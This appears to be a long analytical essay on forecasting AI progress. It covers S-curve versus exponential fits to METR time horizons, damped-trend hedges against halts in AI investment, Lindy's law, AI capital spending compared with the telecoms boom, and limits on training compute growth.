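In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues objected that METR had published no figures to support this.

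They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. Their table gives no units, but the horizons must be in minutes, because if they were in hours, the errors would be larger than the horizons. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
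| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic looks far better than METR's exponential, but much of its advantage comes from the scale. Ge and colleagues fitted it to raw task lengths, while METR fits a straight line to their logarithms. On the raw scale, missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 percent adds about 13 times as much squared error as forecasting ten minutes for a model whose horizon is one minute. On a logarithmic scale, the ten-minute forecast adds about 160 times as much squared error as the 20 percent miss.

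The latest models therefore dominate the Wharton fit, while older models, whose horizons were seconds or minutes, have almost no influence on it. Eight of the 15 models came out between September 2024 and November 2025, and their raw horizons rose almost in a straight line over those 14 months. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, so the procedure placed the inflection point in that period.

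A logistic curve's percentage growth falls from the start, so the curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic scale. By the inflection point on the raw scale, percentage growth has halved. Time horizons on METR's original task suite show no such decline. They have doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole record, although those averages could hide a slowdown in the last few months.

### The base-and-reasoning model

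Ge and colleagues didn't rest their case on the single logistic. They argued that METR's trend combines two technologies, the base model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and reasoning ability is set to zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. In the fitted model, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its inflection point in June 2026.

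Because the two parts multiply, a new technology can keep total growth going as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved this for a simplified model that multiplies any number of evenly spaced logistic curves. In this model, growth is exponential until the first inflection point, continues at a declining rate until the last one, and then stops. On this account, steady exponential progress depends on continued breakthroughs.

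The proof doesn't explain why METR's doubling time got shorter, since growth in the simplified model is fastest at the beginning. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because reasoning switches on partway through. The fitted model also produced a smaller error than METR's exponential on the same data, but this is weak evidence that it forecasts better because it has more parameters.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and they call the comparison with METR's curve unfair because the two methods minimise different errors. They also say that the assumption that abilities multiply needs testing and that two technologies are too few to describe AI progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present levelling off as an alternative, not a forecast.

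The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, which begins with "Position" and states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially." The abstract still describes the aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are.

### The horizons that followed

The single logistic soon failed as a forecast. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes about two months after the supposed inflection point. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above five hours. Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and METR added that model to its public chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the Wharton paper's date.

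METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after that date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records a first estimate of about 14.5 hours for the model, which METR later corrected to about 12. It also lists a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the jump comes from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the Wharton ceiling by the same percentage would still leave it below eight hours.

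METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues moved the series further from that ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The base-and-reasoning model's projections were also too low. They stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, but continuing METR's original seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of only about five hours by then. Opus 4.6 had more than twice that horizon in February. So the S-curve's failure doesn't show that the exponential Ge and colleagues were criticising was right, because that exponential also underestimated growth.

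METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that exponential growth in time horizons is slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason also means that METR can't use its own fit to rule out a fairly close ceiling.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranked the Wharton paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves, ahead of the solar forecasts. United Nations forecasters made a similar mistake when they repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, and in many countries the rates kept falling. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but sees no reason for it to end just when someone analyses it. Anyone who predicts a ceiling should therefore explain what will cause it.

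Alexander's argument is a fair objection to a date taken from a curve fit, but it is weaker against the base-and-reasoning model, which proposes a cause. Ge and colleagues may be right that progress will slow without another breakthrough, even though they were wrong about how much growth remained. They say that whether to expect such a breakthrough is for people who know the field to judge, and can't be determined from the data.

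The longer horizons also don't show that a ceiling is far away. Suppose the current horizon is 40 hours and the ceiling is 400. Growth would still be at 90 percent of its initial rate, so the doubling time would have lengthened by only about 11 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the uncertainty in human task times changed the doubling time by up to 10 percent. A slowdown of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary analysis choices.

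The horizons are less certain than their growth. In the same re-analysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affects every model equally, it changes a fitted ceiling by the same factor but not the inflection date. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on harder tasks, which would also change the doubling time.

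### Four curves through the same data

The clearest demonstration of how little METR's data reveal about the future is a Bayesian re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. The abilities then follow one of four curves over time:

- A straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in task length.
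- A quadratic curve, which accelerates steadily.
- A power law, which can either speed up or slow down.
- A saturating S-curve, which levels off at a maximum ability.

All four curves fitted the data from METR's newer task suite, with models up to GPT-5.2, about equally well. Their estimated scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by at most about six points. The table shows when each curve reaches time horizons of one month and 125 years at 50 percent success. Some forecasters have treated 125 years as the level needed to automate coding.

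| Curve for ability | One month, average date | 125 years, average date | 125 years, 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which curve is right. They are also too narrow because the analysis treats METR's human task times as exact. A forecaster who reported only the straight line's interval of a little over two years would leave out the possibility that the horizon never reaches the threshold.

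The power-law fit favoured acceleration over slowing, but that doesn't rule out the saturating curve, which can also accelerate at first and level off beyond the data. The re-analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data barely changed the starting assumption about that date. METR's series therefore constrains an eventual explosion no better than an eventual ceiling.

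A METR researcher replied that the older models, back to GPT-2, should favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the re-analysis added those models, the four curves' scores still differed by only about three points. But none of the smooth curves closely followed the bend in 2024, and the re-analysis didn't test a line with a break on the full data.

Out-of-sample tests could distinguish these curves only with data from after they start to diverge. Epoch AI tested eight curves on unseen data, but none was an S-curve, and a ceiling ten times the current level would have made little difference over the test's six-month horizon.

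### Benchmarks with a known ceiling

Modis argues that a forecaster needs a good reason to expect logistic growth, such as competition for a limited resource, unless the data already cover a large part of the curve. Benchmark scores are capped at 100 percent, but nobody has identified a comparable limit on task length.

With the ceiling fixed in advance, a forecaster has to estimate only the growth rate and the inflection date. Rearranging the logistic formula turns the problem into fitting a straight line, where s is the score in percent:

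ln(s ÷ (100 − s)) = k × (t − t₀)

If a score rises from 10 to 25 percent in a year, the left side of the equation rises from −2.2 to −1.1, so k is 1.1 a year. The table continues that series under four rules. In the second column, even a perfect model can score only 90 percent because of errors in the answer key. The straight line and the damped trend, which uses a φ of 0.8, both extend the raw score.

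| Years ahead | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 90 | Straight line | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 | 40 | 37 |
| 2 | 75 | 71 | 55 | 47 |
| 3 | 90 | 83 | 70 | 54 |

A 10-point error in the ceiling changes the three-year forecast by only 7 points. For time horizons, though, a tenfold error in the ceiling can change a forecast almost tenfold. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster should also allow for guessing. If guessing earns 25 percent, the fraction becomes (s − 25) ÷ (100 − s).

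The Epoch Capabilities Index formula is another reason to use a logistic curve here. It implies that a benchmark score follows a logistic curve over time if capability rises at a steady rate.

A forecast with a known ceiling can still be wrong if the rate of progress changes. If capability began growing twice as fast once the score reached 25 percent, the score would take one year instead of two to reach 75 percent. A forecaster would need to look for breaks in the trend, preferably in a series such as the ECI that combines many tests.

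Under a rule of thumb proposed for COVID-19, logistic forecasts become reliable once a series passes a third of its ceiling. The researchers who proposed it badly underestimated the ceilings, so Sandberg and colleagues would consider trusting it only when independent evidence fixes the ceiling. Even then, the second half of the curve may not mirror the first. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions are much harder than the rest, scores can rise quickly to 80 percent and then stall, and a logistic curve fitted to the early scores will reach 90 percent too soon.

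## Damping as a hedge when growth depends on investment

Training compute has grown largely because companies spend more on it each year, and lenders or shareholders could stop funding the increases while the technology is still improving. A forecaster worried about this might damp the trend as a hedge, even without expecting a gradual slowdown.

### From a yearly halt risk to a damped trend

Suppose a series grows by g a year on a logarithmic scale, and each year there is a fixed chance, 1 − φ, that growth stops for good. The first year's growth happens with probability φ, so on average it adds φ × g. The second year's growth happens only if the trend survives twice, so it adds φ² × g. Over h years:

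expected log growth = (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × g

This is exactly the damped-trend formula, with φ as the trend's yearly chance of survival, which is how Gardner and McKenzie interpret it. McKenzie and Gardner (2010) explain in *Damped trend exponential smoothing* that this interpretation changed their view of damping. They had thought the straight line was roughly right until it eventually broke down. They now argue that most series behave more like trends that end at random, and that the straight line is only a short-range approximation.

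The table applies a φ of 0.9, or a 10 percent yearly risk of a halt, to a series that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year.

| Years ahead | Chance growth hasn't stopped | Damped trend | Median | Average of the quantity itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.3 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 81% | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| 4 | 66% | 146 | 625 | 422 |
| 6 | 53% | 886 | 15,625 | 8,500 |
| 8 | 43% | 3,800 | 15,625 | 173,000 |
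| 10 | 35% | 12,500 | 15,625 | 3.5 million |

Growth in the damped forecast slows from the first year, but growth is more likely than not to continue unbroken for six years, so the median forecast follows the straight-line trend until then. At six years, the damped forecast is 18 times lower than the median, although both come from the same beliefs.

The last column is different again because it averages the quantity itself, while the damped trend averages logarithms. Averaging the quantity gives far more weight to the futures in which growth continues. Someone estimating the expected number of chips needs that average, which after eight years is 45 times the damped forecast.

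None of these averages is a scenario to plan around. After four years the series must stand at 1, 5, 25, 125 or 625, so it can't be 146. A company planning a data centre would do better to ask what happens if growth stops after two years or doesn't stop at all.

The halt risk probably isn't the main reason damping did well in the forecasting competitions. The mean absolute scaled error, one of their main measures, rewards forecasts of the median, so straight lines would have won at all six yearly horizons if a 10 percent yearly halt risk had been their only problem. Either trends ended more often than that, or damping helped in another way, such as by offsetting noise.

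A forecaster who damps a trend to hedge against a halt in growth should also expect the forecasts to be too low in most years. If the risk of a halt is 10 percent a year, growth has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, so a decade of low forecasts would not prove the hedge wrong. It would be strong evidence against forecasts that growth would level off almost at once, such as the solar projections.

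### Lindy's law and the 22 percent estimate

A halt risk of 10 percent could come from Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten suggests it as a default for people who think AI progress is too mysterious to model. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026, and calculates a 22 percent chance that it ends within another two years.

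In the version of the law behind this figure, the chance that a trend of age t₀ reaches age t is:

chance of survival = t₀ ÷ t

For a seven-year-old trend to reach nine years, that is 7 ÷ 9, or 78 percent, which leaves 22 percent for an earlier end.

Alexander states the law in terms of the average remaining life, but the 22 percent figure assumes the median. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the two versions are incompatible. If the median remaining life always equals the current age, the chance of survival follows the formula above and the average remaining life is infinite. If the average always equals the current age, the chance of survival is the square of the one given by that formula, and the risk over two years rises from 22 to 40 percent.

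The starting date matters just as much. Alexander notes that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and a nine-year-old trend has an 18 percent chance of ending within two years. The faster growth in capabilities that began in spring 2024 was only two years old when Alexander wrote, so it had a 50 percent chance of ending within the same period.

Ord shows that Lindy's law can arise even if trends don't grow sturdier with age. If the yearly risk of a trend ending is constant but unknown, each year it survives is evidence that the risk is low. Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest version of this calculation, gives a run of n successes a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of ending at the next trial. After seven years of growth, the chance is one in nine, equivalent to a φ of 0.89 for the coming year.

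Lindy's law, which Alexander offers as a default against predictions of an imminent levelling-off, is an argument for mildly damping the mean forecast. For a trend that has lasted seven years, it implies an average of 5.9 years' worth of growth over the next ten, the same as a damped trend with a φ of 0.9. The two diverge later because the Lindy average keeps rising without limit, while damped growth approaches a ceiling.

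### Why AI investment is not a black box

This survival formula is also called Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who derived it from the idea that we probably don't observe things at a special moment in their lifetimes. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this derivation fails. Half of all processes now under way are in the first half of their lifetimes, but that helps a forecaster only when a process's age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on which durations were plausible beforehand.

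Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who had not won a World Series since 1917 when Gott applied the rule to them in 1996. The rule implied a 10 percent chance of a title by 2005, while assuming a one-in-thirty chance each season implied 26 percent. The team won in 2005. One result can't settle which figure was better, but the 26 percent estimate used relevant knowledge about how baseball works.

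Caves would use the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scales, and AI investment has several. Companies announce budgets a year ahead, loans fall due on fixed dates, and, according to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. Because construction is already under way, a halt is less likely in the next two years than afterward.

The timing of the risk affects the forecast even if the total risk stays the same. A 3 percent risk of a halt in each of the first two years and 17 percent in each of the next two gives about the same chance of four years of uninterrupted growth as a constant 10 percent. But because the halts come later, the average path reaches 216 instead of 146.

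Ord also finds that the Lindy effect disappears when the risk of ending rises exponentially with age, as the risk of death does for people in later life. An investment boom might be like this. If each step costs several times as much as the one before, each year the boom lasts makes the next year harder to finance.

Alexander would accept much of this, since he thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process and offers Lindy's law only to those who won't try to understand it. His 22 percent figure also covers any change in the trend's shape, including a speed-up, so treating all of it as the risk of a halt would damp the forecast too much.

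### Revenue, orders and construction

Revenue is the best evidence that investment can continue, because revenue can eventually pay for that investment. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped*, from October, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

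Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since it had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd warned that Anthropic might slow to the pace of the field once it could no longer gain by catching up with OpenAI. He also noted that the price of renting AI chips, which normally falls about 30 percent a year, had risen 30 percent in four months. That suggests a shortage of chips rather than of customers.

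Spending plans are still rising. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together expect to spend at least $720 billion in 2026. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 percent to 60 percent.

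Chip orders are consistent with this. NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, up 103 percent from a year earlier, with data-centre revenue up 110 percent. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Based on the gross margin of 74.8 percent in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the goods Nvidia sold in the quarter cost it about $29 billion. The commitments therefore equal about 13 quarters of costs at the current pace, which is a sign of confidence but also a large liability if demand falls.

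Data centre construction indicates future computing capacity furthest in advance. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Data centres take about two years to build, so most of the capacity that will open before late 2028 is already under construction or about to be. If new projects stopped today, the effect would take a long time to appear in capacity figures.

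### Slower chip growth and more borrowing

The supply of computing power is already growing more slowly than it was. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Part of the 2023 surge came from the launch of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022, just after their release, and about 422,000 H100s and H200s, a closely related chip, in the same quarter a year later. Growth that fast from such a small base could not have continued, so the slowdown since then looks more like the end of a one-off jump than a gradual decline in growth.

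It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it is, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The sales data behind that finding ended in July. Since then, Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of Google's shipments of its own AI chips doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026.

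Spending forecasts also imply a slowdown. Growth of 106 percent in 2026 followed by 60 percent in 2027 corresponds to a φ of about 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, which is stronger damping than anything in the table above. The upward revision from 50 percent is a reason not to rely on that figure.

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies' revenue (Todd) | 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 | 8× annualised, early 2026 |
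| Computing power of chips sold (Epoch AI) | 6× in 2023 | 2.5× since 2024 |
| Capital spending by nine cloud firms (TrendForce) | 2.1× in 2026 | 1.6× forecast for 2027 |

Revenue growth has therefore sped up while the growth of investment and hardware has slowed. If that continues, revenue will cover more of the spending, and a halt for lack of money will become less likely. The leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the total supply for a while, because most AI compute probably still goes to other uses and these companies can take a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold at OpenAI. Once the developers can no longer increase their share, scaling at the same pace would require the whole build-out to accelerate. With AI capital spending already approaching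 $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes.

Nvidia itself forecasts slower growth. It expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, 12 percent more than in the previous one. Adjusted for an extra week in the current quarter, growth would be about 4 percent, down from 20 percent in the previous quarter. Companies often forecast cautiously, and this forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

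The buyers increasingly depend on outside money. S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report. S&P expects them to invest more cash than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect the shortfall to end until 2029. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned that complex AI financing makes trouble more likely to spread.

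Investors have become more nervous. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). It was slightly lower still on 4 December. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money and encourage shareholders to question the spending, though they don't directly cut budgets.

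Local opposition could slow construction even if financing remains available. On 3 November, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Developers can often build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it.

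### Cisco and the telecoms boom

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended in the kind of halt that the φ model describes. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to build networks, and Cisco sold much of the equipment, as Nvidia does for AI today. Cisco's sales grew by an average of 43 percent a year from 1997 to 2000, to $18.9 billion. The table extends that trend from July 2000, the end of Cisco's financial year.

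| Year to July | Straight line | Damped, φ = 0.9 | Damped, φ = 0.8 | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $27 billion | $26 billion | $25 billion | $22.3 billion |
| 2002 | $39 billion | $35 billion | $32 billion | $18.9 billion |
| 2003 | $56 billion | $46 billion | $38 billion | $18.9 billion |

Damping reduced the error, but even with a φ of 0.8 the forecast for 2003 was twice the actual figure. A forecast of no growth would have been almost exactly right. Damping would be even less protective for a series growing fivefold a year. If growth stopped immediately, a three-year forecast with a φ of 0.9 would be 51 times the actual figure, compared with 125 times for an undamped forecast.

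In the quarter to January 2001, Cisco's sales were 55 percent higher than a year earlier. In the next quarter they fell 30 percent, and the company wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory that it no longer expected to sell. No method that relied on past sales could have predicted this, so Nvidia's doubled revenue is weak evidence against the worries behind this autumn's share-price falls. Share prices fell earlier than Cisco's sales did. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, ten months before the end of Cisco's last strong quarter. But share prices also fall without a bust following, so they are an unreliable warning.

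Cisco's sales began to grow again in its 2004 financial year and passed their 2001 level a year later. Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout the halt because carriers had built far more capacity than they needed. In AI, a financial halt could stop the growth of training compute while use of existing models kept rising and researchers kept finding cheaper ways to run them. So a forecaster has no reason to apply the same halt risk to all four AI series.

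The telecoms analogy is imperfect because many of the telecoms borrowers were new companies with little revenue, while today's biggest spenders have large profits from other businesses. But that difference is shrinking. Based on secwatch.observer's figures, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew about 71 percent over the past year, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew 195 percent. The second group accounted for more than half of the growth in data-centre revenue, and some of its smaller cloud companies rely heavily on debt.

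One bust is too little evidence to estimate how likely another is. Even if the risk were only 10 percent a year, about 27 percent of booms would end within three years.

### When forecast errors have unequal costs

Two people who agree completely on the risk of a halt can still have good reasons to act on different forecasts. Suppose the cost of an error rises in proportion to its size in orders of magnitude, and being too low costs u per order of magnitude while being too high costs o. The cheapest forecast is then the value that the outcome has the following chance of not exceeding:

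u ÷ (u + o)

When the costs are equal, this is one half, which gives the median. The table shows the distribution used in the earlier example, for four years ahead and a φ of 0.9.

| Outcome after four years | Probability | Chance of this or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 9% | 19% |
| 25 | 8% | 27% |
| 125 | 7% | 34% |
| 625 | 66% | 100% |

An investor who borrows to build data centres may lose far more from empty buildings than from missed sales. If overestimating growth costs four times as much as underestimating it, the investor should plan for the 20th percentile, which is 25-fold growth. That is well below the damped forecast of 146-fold, even though the investor still thinks 625-fold growth is most likely.

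A safety planner usually faces the opposite problem. Preparing too early for powerful systems wastes some money and effort, but being unprepared could cause irreversible harm. If a forecast that is too low is nine times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount, the planner should act on the 90th percentile, which is 625. Damping the forecast as a precaution would make this planner less safe, because it would lead to less preparation.

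Even 625 may be too low for that purpose, because the model allows growth to stop but never to speed up. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled shows that some AI trends can accelerate, so a safety planner needs to add that possibility separately. McKenzie and Gardner also point out that if trends end at random, the range around a damped forecast should be much wider than the standard formula gives, even when the central forecast is the best available.

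## Adjusting trend forecasts for physical and economic limits

A forecaster can damp a forecast without knowing what will slow growth. One who knows of a specific obstacle, such as a shortage of electricity, can instead estimate how much it will slow growth and lower the forecast by that amount. Researchers call this a judgmental adjustment. Companies routinely make such adjustments, so there is good evidence on when they help.

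### What adjustments do to company forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software produced a sales forecast for each product, which staff could then adjust. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

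The table gives results for the three manufacturers from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). Errors are absolute percentages, and the last two columns show how often staff moved the forecast in the right direction.

| Adjustment | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Right direction, smaller half | Right direction, larger half |
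|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 | 55% | 74% |
| Downward | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 | 63% | 79% |

Upward adjustments improved the typical forecast, but a few were so bad that they raised the mean error by a third. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. They calculate that if the manufacturers' staff had made only downward changes, they would have cut the mean error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. In their view, large changes helped more than small ones because making a large change takes nerve, so people do it only when they have solid information, while forecasters made many small changes just to show they were doing their job.

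Adjusting a forecast of AI growth for a limit usually means making a large downward change. Large and downward adjustments did better in companies' forecasts for their own products, but those forecasts looked only one month ahead. Downward changes had an advantage because companies were hopeful about their products, a bias that an outsider who expects AI to stall may not share. The finding about size probably applies better to AI, because large changes tended to rest on solid information, which should help in any field.

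At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32 to 65 percent, largely because staff were estimating how much stock would prevent shortages, not how much they would sell. People forecasting AI trends can avoid this mistake by making the forecast first and then allowing for the fact that some errors do more harm than others.

Shrinking every adjustment can also make forecasts worse. When Fildes and colleagues halved the manufacturers' adjustments in data held back for testing, the mean error fell from 42.5 to 38.1 percent for upward adjustments but rose from 29.8 to 49.3 percent for downward ones. They also found that adjustments against the latest movement in sales, a rough form of manual damping, made little difference to accuracy.

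### Why people expect trends to fade

People tend to damp trends when they extend a graph by eye, placing their forecasts too low for a rising series and too high for a falling one. The usual explanation was that they start from the last point and don't move far enough from it. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested this explanation in three experiments.

In one experiment, each participant saw 20 graphs of simulated sales and predicted the next eight values. People forecast too low on steeply accelerating curves and too high on curves that were already flattening. Staying too close to the last value cannot explain the high forecasts. People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve when the other graphs they saw were steeper. A second experiment with straight lines and rewards for accuracy gave similar results.

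In the last experiment each person saw only one graph, so they could not have been averaging several. People still damped straight and accelerating series and overshot on flattening ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned what growth normally looks like and pull their forecasts toward it. They cite an earlier study in which Israelis damped their forecasts of rising food prices much less than Canadians did, apparently because the Israelis had lived with higher inflation.

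Damping was an error in the experiments because the computer-generated trends continued. Outside the laboratory it can be sensible, and Harvey and Reimers point to the success of damped trends in M1 and M3. But almost nothing in ordinary experience grows fivefold a year, so a feeling that AI growth must soon slow is weak evidence about when it will. The feeling also isn't independent of the competition results, since both reflect how ordinary series behave. A forecaster who damps a trend by formula and then lowers it again because it still looks too steep counts much the same evidence twice, so any further cut needs to be based on information about AI itself.

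### Splitting compute growth into factors

A causal force gives only the direction of a push. To get an amount and a date, a forecaster can split training compute into factors and ask how far each can grow:

training compute = number of chips × useful speed per chip × training time

Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI puts total growth at 5× a year and estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study, gives a reasonable figure of 1.44× a year for chip speed. Dividing 5 by the other two rates leaves about 2.5× a year for the number of chips, which also includes any change in how efficiently developers use them.

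| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.5× | 56% |
| Speed per chip | 1.44× | 23% |
| Training time | 1.4× | 21% |
| All three | 5× | 100% |

Training time has an economic limit because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together at a rate g a year, measured in natural logarithms, and the model is due on a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L years before that date, with less advanced technology, so its result is proportional to:

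L × e^(−g × L)

A training run that must end by a fixed date achieves the most when its length in years, L, is 1 ÷ g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. That matches Epoch's median estimate, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training runs keep getting longer by 1.4× a year, they will reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

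If training time then stops growing and nothing else makes up the difference, compute growth falls to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Epoch also says that longer training has supplied about a third of scaling since 2018, and removing a third of the logarithmic growth would leave 2.9× a year. However, the rates since 2020 imply that longer training supplied only about a fifth.

The table compares this adjustment with damping, starting from December 2026.

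| Forecast | Growth after 3 years | Growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line at 5× a year | 125× | 3,125× |
| Training time stops growing in May 2027 | 52× | 670× |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 51× | 380× |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 23× | 76× |

Over three years the limit has almost the same effect as a φ of 0.9. After that, damping lowers the forecast more.

Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. The number of chips in the largest run would have to grow 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×. Because chips are also getting faster, the computing power devoted to the largest run would then grow 5× a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows only 2.5× a year, so the largest run's share of the supply would have to double roughly every year, which can't continue for long.

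The limit on training length also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch's range, the best training length would drop to 5.7 months, which is shorter than the roughly seven and a half months that runs should already last on Epoch's trend. Faster algorithmic progress could therefore slow the growth of training compute while capabilities improve more quickly, so it would be a mistake to apply this adjustment to a capability forecast.

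### Power, chips, data and latency to 2030

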